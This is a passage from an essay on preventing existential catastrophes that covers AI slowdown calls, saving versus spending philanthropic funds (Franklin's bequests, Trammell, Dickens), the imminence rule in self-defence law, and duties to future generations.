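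In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace mattered and that Musk, whose company also builds AI, endorsed the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, published the same month. Although several developers were publicly worried, there was no agreed signal that it was time to act, much as Yudkowsky had predicted.

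Companies have mixed motives for such calls, because a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. But the calls suggest that some people building AI thought safety work needed more time than it would get. More research ten years earlier might have helped, though much of it would have concerned the wrong kind of system. Political influence and trust between governments would have been useful whatever kind of system was built, which is a point in favour of Ord's general resources.

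A late pause also needs early preparation. Bostrom imagines the United States and China suspending large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. The two governments could wait until they knew more about the systems to decide whether to pause, but they would need to agree well beforehand on who could inspect the centres and what the inspectors could see.

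## Funds that wait: the argument for saving resources

A funder who wants to prevent catastrophes could invest her money now and spend a larger sum later. Benjamin Franklin made a similar choice in 1789. His will had set aside £2,000 to make Philadelphia's Schuylkill River navigable, but he came to think this would hardly help with so big a job. In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*, a ruling by Massachusetts's highest court, Wilkins (1960) infers that Franklin preferred to have up to £100,000 available in a hundred years.

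Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century.

### What became of Franklin's money

Both funds grew a great deal but fell short of Franklin's forecasts, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. The table takes Boston's final sum from Greaney (1993), in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*, a later ruling by the same court. It converts Franklin's forecasts into dollars at the rate Boston got, $4,444 for its £1,000.

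| | Boston | Philadelphia | Franklin's forecast for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| After about one century | $391,000 | $172,350 (in 1907) | £131,000, or $582,000 |
| After about two centuries | $4.6 million | $2 million | £4,061,000, or $18 million |

Prices also rose over those two centuries. Butterfield (1990), in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*, reports a historian's rough estimate that £2,000 in 1790 bought as much as $1 million in 1990. By that estimate, Boston's final $4.5 million was worth about nine times the original gift, even though the city had withdrawn three quarters of the fund after the first century. If the city had left everything invested, the gift would have grown about 38-fold after inflation, or 1.8 per cent a year.

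The money outlasted its original purpose of lending to tradesmen. By 1836 less than 6 per cent of Boston's fund was out on loan, and the managers made the last loan in 1886. Apprenticeships were dying out, and borrowers struggled to find guarantors. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, Franklin's heirs sued in 1891, which delayed the first payout. After further disputes over who controlled the fund, Boston used the money for a technical school, which opened in 1908.

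In 1958 the state legislature tried to give that school the rest of the fund early, but the court refused. It also blocked a 1977 plan to give the money to Boston University. In 1990 politicians wanted to spend it on fighting youth gangs, building cheap housing or reducing the state's deficit. In Philadelphia one plan was a concert by the singer Aretha Franklin, until public criticism led the mayor to appoint a panel. The panel recommended grants for young people learning a trade. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* records that the institute, a science museum in Philadelphia, received $850,000.

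The river did not need Franklin's £100,000 in the end, because a private company had made it navigable by 1825.

His bequests show that a fund can survive for two centuries and that courts can protect it from politicians. But people still talk about these funds partly because they survived. In 1547 the English crown seized the chantries, which were endowments people had left to pay for prayers for their souls, often intending them to last forever.

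### Trammell's case for patience

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, has given the best-known modern argument for waiting. It starts from the fact that most people and governments are impatient, as the surveys on discounting suggest. They pay interest to have money sooner, and somebody who cares equally about people at all times can profit from this. In the standard model of saving, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's work of 1928, the interest rate is

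r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is how fast they get richer, and γ is again how quickly extra money loses its value.

Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent, people get 2 per cent richer each year, and γ is 1. Impatience then accounts for the other 3 percentage points. A dollar invested for a century becomes about $131. The people it could help will be about seven times as rich by then, so each dollar will do only a seventh as much good, but the $131 will still do about 18 times as much good as one dollar does today. Trammell adds that since most other donors spend too soon, a patient donor should save even more to make up for it.

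In 2021 Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund to put this idea into practice. The fund invests donations and may hold them for decades or centuries, though its managers can spend sooner if they find an exceptional opportunity. Five years is far too short to test such a plan, because problems can take much longer to appear, as Boston's shortage of suitable apprentices did.

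Trammell's argument applies especially well to giving cash to poor people, because there will probably be poor people to help in the future. It applies less well to existential risk, since a catastrophe may come before the donor spends anything.

### What waiting gains and loses

A donor who waits can earn investment returns and learn more about threats that are hard to see clearly from far off. But the donor may also miss good opportunities, lose the fund to a government or a dishonest trustee, or leave it to people who use it for something else. Humanity may also die out before the money is spent. The probability of a catastrophe in a given year, provided that none has happened before, is called the hazard rate.

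To compare these effects, suppose that a fund earns 4 per cent a year after inflation. Learning makes each dollar 1 per cent more useful every year, and missed opportunities make it 2 per cent less useful. There is also a 1 per cent chance each year that the fund is lost or goes to another purpose. If h is the hazard rate, a dollar saved for t years does this many times as much good as a dollar spent now:

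(1.04 × 1.01 × 0.98 × 0.99 × (1 − h))^t

Over 50 years, the results are:

| Hazard rate per year | Chance that humanity survives 50 years | Good done by $1 saved, compared with $1 spent now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 2.4 times |
| 1% | 61% | 1.6 times |
| 2% | 36% | 0.9 times |
| 3% | 22% | 0.6 times |

Waiting is better than spending now if the hazard rate is below about 1.9 per cent a year. The result depends just as much on the other figures. If the fund earned only 1.8 per cent, as Franklin's gift to Boston might have done, waiting would be worse even at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent.

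### Dickens's model

In 2020 Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy and investing, built a model of this choice for existential risk. He assumes that halving the risk costs a fixed amount at first and that each further halving costs twice as much as the one before. If the risk is 0.2 per cent a year, humanity can expect to last about 500 years. The first halving adds 500 years to that. The second costs twice as much and adds 1,000, so a dollar spent on either halving adds the same expected time.

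Waiting a century multiplies the money by (1 + r)^100, where r is now the return after inflation, but the donor can spend it only if humanity survives, which has a probability of (1 − h)^100. Waiting is therefore better whenever the return is higher than the hazard rate, apart from a tiny correction. Even a modest return exceeds both the 0.23 per cent a year that Dickens got by averaging published estimates of existential risk and the highest of those estimates, 0.71 per cent.

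Taken literally, the model has the absurd result that the donor never spends anything, because if waiting a century is better than spending now, waiting another will be better again. Dickens points out that the fund would eventually own a large share of the world's wealth and could not keep growing at the same rate.

A more realistic change is to include what other people will spend. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, the hazard rate is 0.2 per cent, and the first halving costs $10 million. If nobody else spends anything, waiting is better at any return above 0.2 per cent. If others will spend $10 billion a century from now, the return has to exceed 1.2 per cent, and if they will spend $1 trillion, it has to exceed 5.5 per cent. The required return rises because others would make the future much safer, so surviving until then matters more, and the donor's own money would add little by then.

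The model also assumes that a reduction in risk lasts forever. If it lasts only a century, the donor should spread her spending over time, because even a huge sum spent in one century can only remove that century's risk. Early spending can also attract other donors, which is part of what Ord meant by growth. Dickens concludes, with little confidence, that donors should spread their spending over time but probably spend at a fairly high rate. This seems a better guide than his basic model, which leaves out nearly everything that favours spending early.

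### Is this an unusually important time?

Saving makes more sense if better opportunities lie ahead. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2020 that they probably do. If humanity may last 10,000 centuries, he reasoned, one should start by giving this century only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. He did not think the evidence was strong enough to overcome such low odds. People also keep learning what matters. A donor in 1600 who wanted to shape the distant future might well have paid to spread a religious doctrine that few people now hold.

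The 1 in 10,000 figure comes from treating this century as a random draw from all centuries, even though early centuries can affect later ones and not the reverse. To justify giving now, a donor also needs to believe only that her money would do more good now than the larger sum would do later, not that this is the most influential century. And if MacAskill's later forecast with Moorhouse of an intelligence explosion is right, this is an unusual time.

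The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they learn to make world-altering technology. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that if existential risk is high today, the enormous value people attach to reducing it depends on this hypothesis.

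Thorstad starts with a model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to survive only four centuries. Halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving it, and survivors could expect about five centuries' worth of value, counting this one, so the gain is half a century's worth. If the risk were 2 per cent, halving it would add only one percentage point, but survivors could expect 50 centuries' worth, so the gain would be the same. A higher risk does not make halving it more valuable, because it also makes the expected future shorter. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives are possible only if the risk falls very low.

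Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, raises the chance of reaching safety from 64 to 65.6 per cent. A safe future is worth about 10,000 centuries, so the cut is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same cut is worth about a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the period ends. *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's later version of the paper, compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. She should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she should probably enjoy the time she has.

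Even if the time of perils hypothesis is true, a donor may do better to save than to spend at once. In the two-century example, cutting the second century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, the same as cutting the first's, because humanity has to survive both. A donor who saved for a century and could then afford a bigger cut would do better. If she waited for two centuries, the danger would be over, and cutting the next century's risk by a tenth would be worth only about 0.06 of a century. She would therefore need to spend the money before the danger ends, and she doesn't know when that will be.

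### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad thinks the evidence for the hypothesis is weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But a government representing 5 per cent of the world's people already has a reason to protect them, so uniting the world would make prevention at most 20 times as important to it, while the risk in the example above has to fall 2,000-fold. Thorstad also doesn't expect space settlement to reduce the risk enough, because it would protect people mainly from natural disasters. Ord puts the existential risk from those at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks together.

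The best argument for the hypothesis is economic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe safety as a luxury. As people get richer, giving up some consumption hurts them less and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. In the paper's model, technology always adds to the danger. But if extra consumption matters little enough to people once they are rich, a sensible government eventually increases safety faster than technology reduces it, so the risk rises and then falls towards zero.

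This answers Thorstad's complaint that an earlier version blamed the danger on consumption instead of technology, but not his doubt that governments will choose sensibly, since each country would rather leave the burden to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that anyone who believes the risk is high and still hopes for a long future has to hope the risk will fall, but that doesn't make a fall more likely.

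Their argument also counts against waiting, which is a problem for Trammell. If richer societies will spend heavily on safety, a private fund will add little later. In that case, a donor should spend now, according to Dickens's model.

### When danger makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that people save and prepare less when they realise that humanity is in danger. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying and M the yearly chance that humanity dies out. A purely selfish person counts next year's benefits at (1 − m)(1 − M) of their value, and doesn't care which of the two might kill her. If she cares about her descendants as much as herself and the population is steady, she counts them at 1 − M, because her children can enjoy what she doesn't live to enjoy, unless humanity dies out.

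If such a person raises her estimate of M from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, a benefit 50 years away counts for 61 per cent of its value instead of 95 per cent. She becomes less willing to pay for any long-term project, including one that would prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner see an exception when people believe that a particular measure will reduce the risk, because this belief also leads them to expect a longer future.

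This result applies to ideal people in a model, and Growiec and Prettner don't test it on real people or work out how much prevention people would buy. A greater danger leaves more to prevent, and in Thorstad's simple model, halving a large risk is worth as much as halving a small one. So the paradox arises mainly if large risks are harder to halve. The exception may matter more in practice, since it suggests that campaigners should discuss both the danger and what would reduce it.

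The paper also shows a limit to Trammell's argument. A patient donor can profit from other people's impatience if that impatience is a mistake, but if they are impatient because everyone may die soon, she has the same reason to hurry.

### What money cannot buy later

Saved money is most useful for things that people can buy quickly once they know what they need. A fund could pay for a spacecraft after astronomers find an asteroid, or for food factories after a nuclear war. It could not make up for years in which nobody looked for the asteroid or tested designs for the factories, and no amount of money could remove mirror bacteria from the soil.

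A donor can therefore divide her money according to whether each measure can wait. Surveys, treaties and training may start too late if she delays, so she should pay for those now even if her investments are doing well. She can save for equipment that is quick to buy and likely to get better or cheaper.

Money saved for a catastrophe must be available in an emergency. Benjamin Franklin fixed the dates on which the trustees of his bequest to Boston could spend the money, and the courts held the city to them. That protected the fund from politicians, but it would also have made the money unavailable if a disaster had threatened Boston in 1960. A fund against catastrophes has to let its trustees spend everything at short notice, which also makes it easier for them to spend it badly.

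## Self-defence law: what the requirement of imminence is for

Self-defence law has traditionally allowed force only against an imminent attack, because a government that uses force too early may kill people who would never have harmed anyone. That is a worse mistake than spending an emergency fund too early, which wastes money. If the imminence requirement applied to all work on existential risk, it would rule out nearly everything people could usefully do early.

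The best-known statement of the rule comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were camped on Navy Island in the Niagara River. American sympathisers were helping them, and the *Caroline* carried supplies to the island. On the night of the 29th, a force from Canada crossed to the American side, attacked the people on board, set the boat on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died.

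The British government called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that it would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In the same letter, published in *Diplomatic and Official Papers*, he wanted proof that the attackers could not have waited for daylight, warned the people on board, or simply seized the boat. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, answered that the two governments agreed on the principle and that the only question was whether the raid satisfied it. Scholars still disagree about that, according to *The Merits of the Case*. The Nuremberg Tribunal later used Webster's words when it judged Germany's invasion of Norway.

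Taken literally, the test is too strict. People who organise a raid across a river have had a moment for deliberation, and so have most people who plan their defence at all. How far the test should be relaxed depends on what the requirement of imminence is for.

### Imminence as evidence that force is necessary

In *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, Allhoff (2019) argues that imminence matters only because it helps people see when force is necessary. If an attack is far off, the victim can usually run away or call the police, so she doesn't need to use force yet. But in unusual cases, the only chance to stop an attack comes well before it.

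Allhoff imagines a man, Albert, who is locked in a cell with nobody to call for help. His enemy Bertha is about to fetch twenty people to attack him. Albert has a pistol with one bullet, which would stop Bertha now but would be useless against a crowd. He will die if he waits until the attack is imminent, and Allhoff thinks he is permitted to shoot Bertha before then.

The drafters of the Model Penal Code, a template that American states can use for their criminal law, had a similar case in mind. They required that force be "immediately necessary", and explained that a person might use it to stop an assailant from going for reinforcements. Most states have kept the stricter requirement of imminence. In international law, Oakley (2020) agrees with the drafters. *Through the Looking Glass* discusses the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and treats imminence as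 one relevant factor and necessity as the key one.

Necessity can still be a demanding test. In 1978 Nebraska's Supreme Court heard the appeal of Schroeder, a prisoner who owed his cellmate $3,000 in gambling debts. The cellmate said he might collect some of it that night by assaulting him, and Schroeder stabbed the cellmate while he slept. The court rejected Schroeder's claim of self-defence because no assault was imminent. A dissenting judge pointed out that nobody could expect Schroeder to stay awake every night. Allhoff thinks the claim should fail for a different reason, that Schroeder could have asked the warden for help. But Schroeder had already asked for a transfer and apparently got no response, which makes Allhoff's answer less convincing.

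Necessity also affects when to act. Suppose a kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill her on Saturday. He brings her food each morning, and she could kill him and escape on any morning up to Friday. The police have a 10 per cent chance of finding her each day. If she waits from Monday to Friday, there is a 34 per cent chance that they will find her first and nobody will have to die. She should therefore wait, provided she can still succeed on Friday. If hunger is making her weaker, she may have to act sooner.

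A measure against an existential risk has to begin early enough to be finished before the catastrophe, so a slow one, such as building a sea wall, can be necessary while the danger is still distant. Planners seldom know the date, so they have to decide how large a chance of being late they will accept.

This reading also limits early action, because a harsh measure is unnecessary if a milder one would work. If funders can prevent the creation of mirror bacteria for the next decade by refusing grants, it is unnecessary for the police to arrest biologists.

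### Imminence as a limit on force

Ferzan objects in *Defending Imminence* that this way of thinking accounts only for what the defender needs. She regards self-defence as a limited right to respond to aggression. A person who might attack one day has not yet committed aggression, and an imminent attack is the act that makes him an aggressor.

Ferzan supports this with an example she credits to the legal scholar Larry Alexander, which Allhoff discusses at length. A hot-tempered man always carries a gun and shoots fast. His friend is having an affair with his wife, expects her to confess sooner or later, and knows that her husband will then kill him. Ferzan thinks the friend may not kill the husband first, because the husband has planned nothing and does not even know about the affair.

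Allhoff replies that the friend could move to another state or ask for police protection, so killing would not be necessary. He accepts that the friend could kill if that were the only way to survive. This is hard to believe, since the husband would lose his right to life merely because somebody had correctly predicted what he would do. But a strict rule of imminence has an unwelcome result too, since Albert would have to let Bertha leave and then wait for the crowd. Bertha differs from the husband because she has formed a plan to kill and started to carry it out, and that difference seems to matter more than the number of hours left.

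Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, offers a compromise. He reserves the term self-defence for force against an ongoing or imminent attack. Force against other threats can be right, but it needs a separate and stricter justification, which he takes from German law. A person under attack does not have to run extra risks for the attacker's sake. She may shoot a culpable attacker even if a taser would give her a 99 per cent chance of survival. Someone who uses force against a more distant threat must show more restraint, and if he does very serious harm, his targets are permitted to fight back. By the same reasoning, a country that bombs another because of a forecast may start a war in which both sides are entitled to fight.

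Steinhoff adds that the attack must be imminent, but the harm need not be. If someone is about to fire a ray gun that will kill its victim ten years later, the victim may defend himself now. By the same reasoning, the police could use force against a man who was about to deliberately release a mirror bacterium, even if nobody would fall ill for years.

The imminence requirement limits the use of force, so it does not apply to most early work on existential risk. A government that maps the orbits of asteroids, pays for research or stores seed uses no force against anyone. Objecting that an asteroid survey is premature because no impact is imminent misapplies a rule about harming people. Taxpayers have to pay for the survey, but governments also tax people for roads without claiming an emergency.

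Bans fall somewhere in between. A law against making mirror bacteria threatens scientists with punishment, but governments also forbid drunk driving even when no crash is imminent. Such laws are public, apply to everyone, and are easy to obey. A raid on a laboratory because of what its staff might decide to do next year is much harder to defend.

### Bostrom's strike and his surveillance

A war is pre-emptive if it forestalls an imminent attack, and preventive if the threat is further off. Allhoff's example of a pre-emptive war is the 1967 war, when Egypt mobilised forces on Israel's border and Israel struck Egypt's airfields first.

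By that definition, the "pre-emptive" force that Bostrom defended in 2002 was preventive. In the passage that *Democratising Risk* quotes, he imagined a state developing tiny robots that could destroy the biosphere, outside the control of any treaty. He wrote that the mere decision to go ahead "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", and that other countries could then violate that state's sovereignty.

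This would satisfy Ferzan's condition only by definition. A state might want such robots for medicine or industry and intend no harm. It would then be reckless, like a man who keeps dynamite in a block of flats. His neighbours may stop him, but they should first demand that he remove it.

In 2019 Bostrom extended this kind of reasoning to surveillance. If some future invention let almost anyone devastate civilisation, the only protection might be to watch everybody all the time. He described a system in which everyone would have to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials could send police or drones. In some scenarios, he added, the system would have to be working before anyone made the invention. The argument has the same form as the one for the sea wall, but surveillance would do much more damage than a sea wall if the threat never came.

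Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp fear that rulers would use such arguments to gain powers and then keep them. They call the habit of seizing emergency powers in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". They point out that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the Act still broadly underpins American surveillance. The fear of nuclear war likewise left the president alone able to order a nuclear attack.

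Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disasters. This is weak evidence that the powers did harm, because a government may use them when its rescue effort is already failing. Their stronger point is that armies, powerful states and large technology firms would run the surveillance, since they control most of the equipment, and that they also build many of the dangerous technologies.

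The philosophers Peter Singer and Phil Torres have warned that focusing mainly on existential risk could lead people to justify almost any action. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, as Bostrom estimates, a strike that killed a million people would be expected to save more lives than it took if it reduced the risk of extinction by just over one in ten billion. No intelligence agency could distinguish such a reduction from none, or from a small increase. The usual requirement that force be proportionate to the danger therefore rules out almost nothing, which is a good reason to want a second limit that does not depend on how much is at stake.

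Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies by agreement, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge proposals for reducing existential risk. They mention the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed further research. Agreement is milder than force, so a government that has not tried it can hardly call force necessary, but it does not help with a state that refuses to agree.

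### The invasion of Iraq

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. It gave self-defence as one of its legal grounds, although Iraq had neither attacked it nor massed troops on its borders. As Ferzan recounts, the Bush administration argued that once an enemy used weapons of mass destruction, it would be too late to stop him. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, it proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to such enemies. On this reasoning, there might be almost no warning, so waiting was too dangerous. More than 70 per cent of Americans supported the war.

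As an argument about timing, this was reasonable. It also assumed that Iraq had the weapons and would use them or hand them to terrorists, and the invaders found none. Critics of preventive war conclude that if need alone can justify an attack, a government only has to persuade itself and its voters of the need. Outsiders can often see troops gathering at a border, but they usually cannot check secret intelligence about what another government has or intends.

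Even fairly good intelligence can produce more false alarms than true ones when real threats are rare. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 suspicious weapons programmes would lead to an attack, and that analysts identify 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They will recommend about 14 strikes, and about two thirds of these will hit harmless programmes. Astronomers also raise more false alarms than true ones, but a false alarm about an asteroid takes up little more than telescope time.

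Allhoff himself thinks the best defence of the imminence requirement is practical, because it restrains people who are too eager to call force necessary. This restraint seems most valuable when a government judges its own case in secret. But a state that obeys the rule might forgo the one strike that would have saved everybody. The UN Security Council could authorise an exception if it found the evidence convincing, though any of its five permanent members could veto it.

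### How much evidence each measure needs

As with the ban on mirror bacteria, a measure is worth its cost if the chance that it prevents the loss is higher than its cost divided by the loss. A $100 million seed store that could prevent $1 trillion of damage is worth building if the chance that it does so is above 1 in 10,000, so a plausible account of the danger may be enough to justify it. Surveys and basic research need even less prior evidence, since people do them partly to find out whether there is a danger.

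The more a restriction burdens people and the harder it is to lift, the more evidence a government should have before imposing it. The case against mirror bacteria rests on theory and indirect experiments, but that is enough to justify a ban that would burden almost nobody. Before monitoring every biologist's private messages, a government should have evidence that somebody is trying to make the bacteria and that inspecting laboratories would not be enough. It should also let the power expire unless legislators renew it, and allow people to challenge it in court.

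By the same calculation, a strike that would kill 100,000 people is worthwhile if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of saving a million. That is far too low a standard for killing people who may have done nothing wrong. A government should be close to certain, and should have evidence that a particular group has begun to do something that would cause the catastrophe, because a great many groups are capable of causing one.

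Without an agreement on inspections, states that suspect a laboratory may have to choose between trusting its owners and bombing it. Early diplomacy can make this choice less likely if it produces an agreement that lets them inspect the laboratory first.

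## Hazards left to later generations: when prevention becomes a duty

The law of self-defence limits what people may do before a threat is imminent. A separate question is whether they must act early to protect others who may not be born for a century. Philosophers have often approached this question through cases in which someone leaves a danger behind.

### Broken glass and a leaking parcel

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood. A hundred years later it wounds a child, who would have been unharmed if Parfit had buried it safely. Parfit thinks it does not matter that the child did not exist when he left the glass, or that the child could never have done anything for him in return. He compares the case to shooting an arrow into a distant wood and wounding a stranger. If the archer should have known that somebody might be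 there, it is no excuse that the victim was far away or that the archer could not tell who it was.

Richard and Val Routley's *Nuclear Energy and Obligations to the Future* (1978) describes a crowded bus on a very long journey. Passengers get on and off, and the drivers change many times. Early on, a man puts on board a parcel of toxic, explosive gas addressed to a distant town. He knows that the thin container is unlikely to last the whole way, and that a large pothole or a thief could break it sooner. If it breaks, the gas will probably kill some passengers.

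The man says that the gas may not escape, that the bus may crash first, and that a smooth journey is the driver's responsibility anyway. The Routleys think most of his excuses sound like a bad joke. His main one is that his firm can't afford a better container, and that his employees and his village will suffer if it goes bankrupt. The Routleys reply that people are not generally entitled to get out of trouble by putting uninvolved people in danger.

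They were writing about nuclear waste, some of which would stay dangerous for up to a million years, while nuclear fission might supply energy for only about 150 years. By their estimate, 30,000 generations would bear a risk so that five could use more energy. Those later generations would be worse off than the bus passengers, who could escape the risk by getting off.

How well the comparison fits depends on how secure the container is. The physicist Bernard Cohen had already argued that engineers could store the waste satisfactorily deep underground. The Routleys wanted a method that was safe beyond reasonable doubt for the whole period. That standard is very high, and burning coal instead would leave later generations a warmer planet. But even someone who trusts deep burial can agree that it would be wrong to bury the waste carelessly just because its victims would live much later.

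Some philosophers have argued that people owe the distant future nothing, because obligations arise from love, agreements or mutual help, which cannot exist between people centuries apart. The Routleys reply with a hypothetical case in which scientists put a cobalt bomb into orbit, merely to test a device, and set it to explode in several hundred years. If nobody owes the distant future anything, the scientists do no wrong to the people the bomb will kill. The Routleys also criticise the philosopher John Passmore for suggesting that each generation has obligations only to the next, which will look after the one after that. The bomb would not hurt the next generation, and that generation might be unable to stop it.

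### Does a death matter less because it comes later?

Governments often discount future harms. Parfit points out that at 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He accepts that there can be good reasons to give some future effects less weight, but thinks the passage of time is not one of them. *An attack on the social discount rate* (1981) also rejects other bases for discounting, including uncertainty, the return that money could earn in the meantime, the greater wealth of later people, and special ties to those who are close.

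Uncertainty about whether future people will exist does justify some discounting. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that humanity dies out, there is about a 90 per cent chance that anybody will be around in a century for a leak to harm. Deaths from that leak should then count for about 90 per cent as much as deaths today. At an annual discount rate of 5 per cent, they would count for less than 1 per cent as much.

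An extra dollar helps a rich person less than a poor one, but a rich person's death is no less bad. Investment returns may be a reason to save money and help more people later, as Trammell recommends, but this is a choice between two ways of helping and doesn't make later deaths matter less. This plan also helps nobody if the government never saves the money.

Cowen and Parfit's example of Cleopatra's dessert makes discounting look absurd by applying it to people alive today, who once belonged to the distant future. Few of them would agree that their lives matter less than her dessert. A supporter of discounting might reply that a democracy should follow its voters, who do discount. According to Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises their 1992 paper, Cowen and Parfit do not accept this as an ethical argument, because the people who would lose are future generations, who have no vote.

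Discounting also affects people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) assumes a 3 per cent rate of pure impatience and 25 years between generations. A government that used this rate would value the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice as highly as their children's and four times as highly as their grandchildren's, which few grandparents would want.

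Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes that moral philosophers broadly agree that the rate of pure impatience should be zero, but thinks they may have overlooked partiality. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, and perhaps a generation may favour the generations closest to it. This is a better argument for discounting than impatience. But parents may not leave broken glass where only strangers' children play, so partiality can justify helping some people first but not harming the others. It is also hard to see why concern should shrink at a steady rate. If it halved with each generation, someone ten generations away would count for about a thousandth as much as someone today.

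*The cross-sectional implications of the social discount rate* argues that a government whose discount rate was far below the market interest rate would have to treat people of different ages very unequally. This may be a reason for governments to be careful when comparing sums of money across time, but it is no reason to think a later death is less bad.

### Creating a danger and failing to remove one

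The child in the wood and the passengers on the bus are victims of people who created a danger. Most work on existential risk addresses dangers that the people trying to prevent them did not create. For example, nobody alive put the asteroids into their orbits, so a government that fails to look for them is more like a walker who passes broken glass that somebody else left.

The Routleys distinguish constraints against harming people from obligations to help them. A constraint applies to anyone who can foresee the effects of what he does, so the man with the parcel cannot escape it by saying that he never promised the passengers anything. An obligation to help people, or to make special sacrifices for them, may need a further basis, such as a promise or a relationship. *The Morally Desirable Option for Nuclear Power Production* similarly gives the present generation one duty not to harm later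 ones and another to sustain their well-being as far as energy resources allow. It holds that stronger reasons can override either duty. This qualification matters because one way to reduce the harm, a new fuel cycle that greatly shortens the life of the waste, would put extra burdens on people now.

The distinction affects how much people must pay. The sender of the parcel must either buy a proper container, even if it ruins his firm, or not send the parcel. The walker should pick up glass she happens to see, but she needn't spend her savings searching every wood in the country.

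A defence takes time to build, but a biologist can immediately refrain from making mirror bacteria. A duty not to create a risk can therefore apply as soon as someone is able to create it, however far off the harm may be.

If nuclear weapons and powerful AI are as dangerous as many experts fear, the governments that keep the weapons and the companies that build the AI are in much the same position as the man with the parcel. Most citizens are somewhere between him and the walker. Someone who uses electricity from a reactor her parents' generation built did not create the waste, but she benefits from the reactor, so she seems to owe the waste's later victims more than the walker would.

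### When the duty to reduce a risk begins

One plausible proposal is that people who did not create a risk have a duty to reduce it once they can know about it, they can do something useful, the chance to act will pass if they wait, and the burden of acting is reasonable.

Parfit's archer is guilty only if he should have known that somebody might be in the wood. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, asks how far people are responsible for risks to future generations when the effects are so uncertain. The makers of CFCs could hardly have known about the threat to the ozone layer in 1930, but they could have known after Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper.

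But what people can know depends partly on how hard they look. Scientists talked about the dangers of mirror life for decades before anyone assessed them thoroughly. If ignorance always excused people, they could avoid a duty by never investigating. Anyone who introduces a powerful new technology should therefore have to look for dangers before there is evidence of any.

People have a duty to prevent a hazard only if they can do something useful about it, so whole generations are exempt from some duties. Nobody in 1800, for example, could have deflected an asteroid. Ord's doubts about early AI research suggest a weaker excuse, that most of what people could do in 2014 would turn out to be useless. But people who can't yet build a defence can often still study the threat or train others to study it.

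The condition about delay is too strict. A town that waits five years to start its sea wall can still build it, but a flood is more likely to come before the wall is finished. The council needs a good reason for exposing people to that extra risk. A better condition would require only that waiting would make things significantly worse. No condition about delay should apply to someone who creates a danger. A man who drops glass in a wood can't leave it there because other people will have a hundred years to pick it up.

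The hardest question is what counts as a reasonable cost. NASA's asteroid telescope costs $1.2 billion, or less than $4 per American, which is surely reasonable. A Martian city of a million people would cost vastly more, and nobody knows whether it would work. For projects between these extremes, people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much a generation must give up.

Even when all four conditions hold, somebody has to prevent the hazard. If the duty falls on humanity as a whole, each country can wait for another to act. Governments are the obvious candidates because they can tax people and already have a duty to protect their citizens, but that duty less clearly covers foreigners and people not yet born.

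### Victims who would not otherwise have been born

Parfit also found a serious difficulty in the idea that present people can harm future ones. He believed that a person's parents would have had a different child if they had conceived a month earlier or later. A policy that changes how people live also changes whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, probably nobody alive in the community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. Parfit asked how many people today could say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

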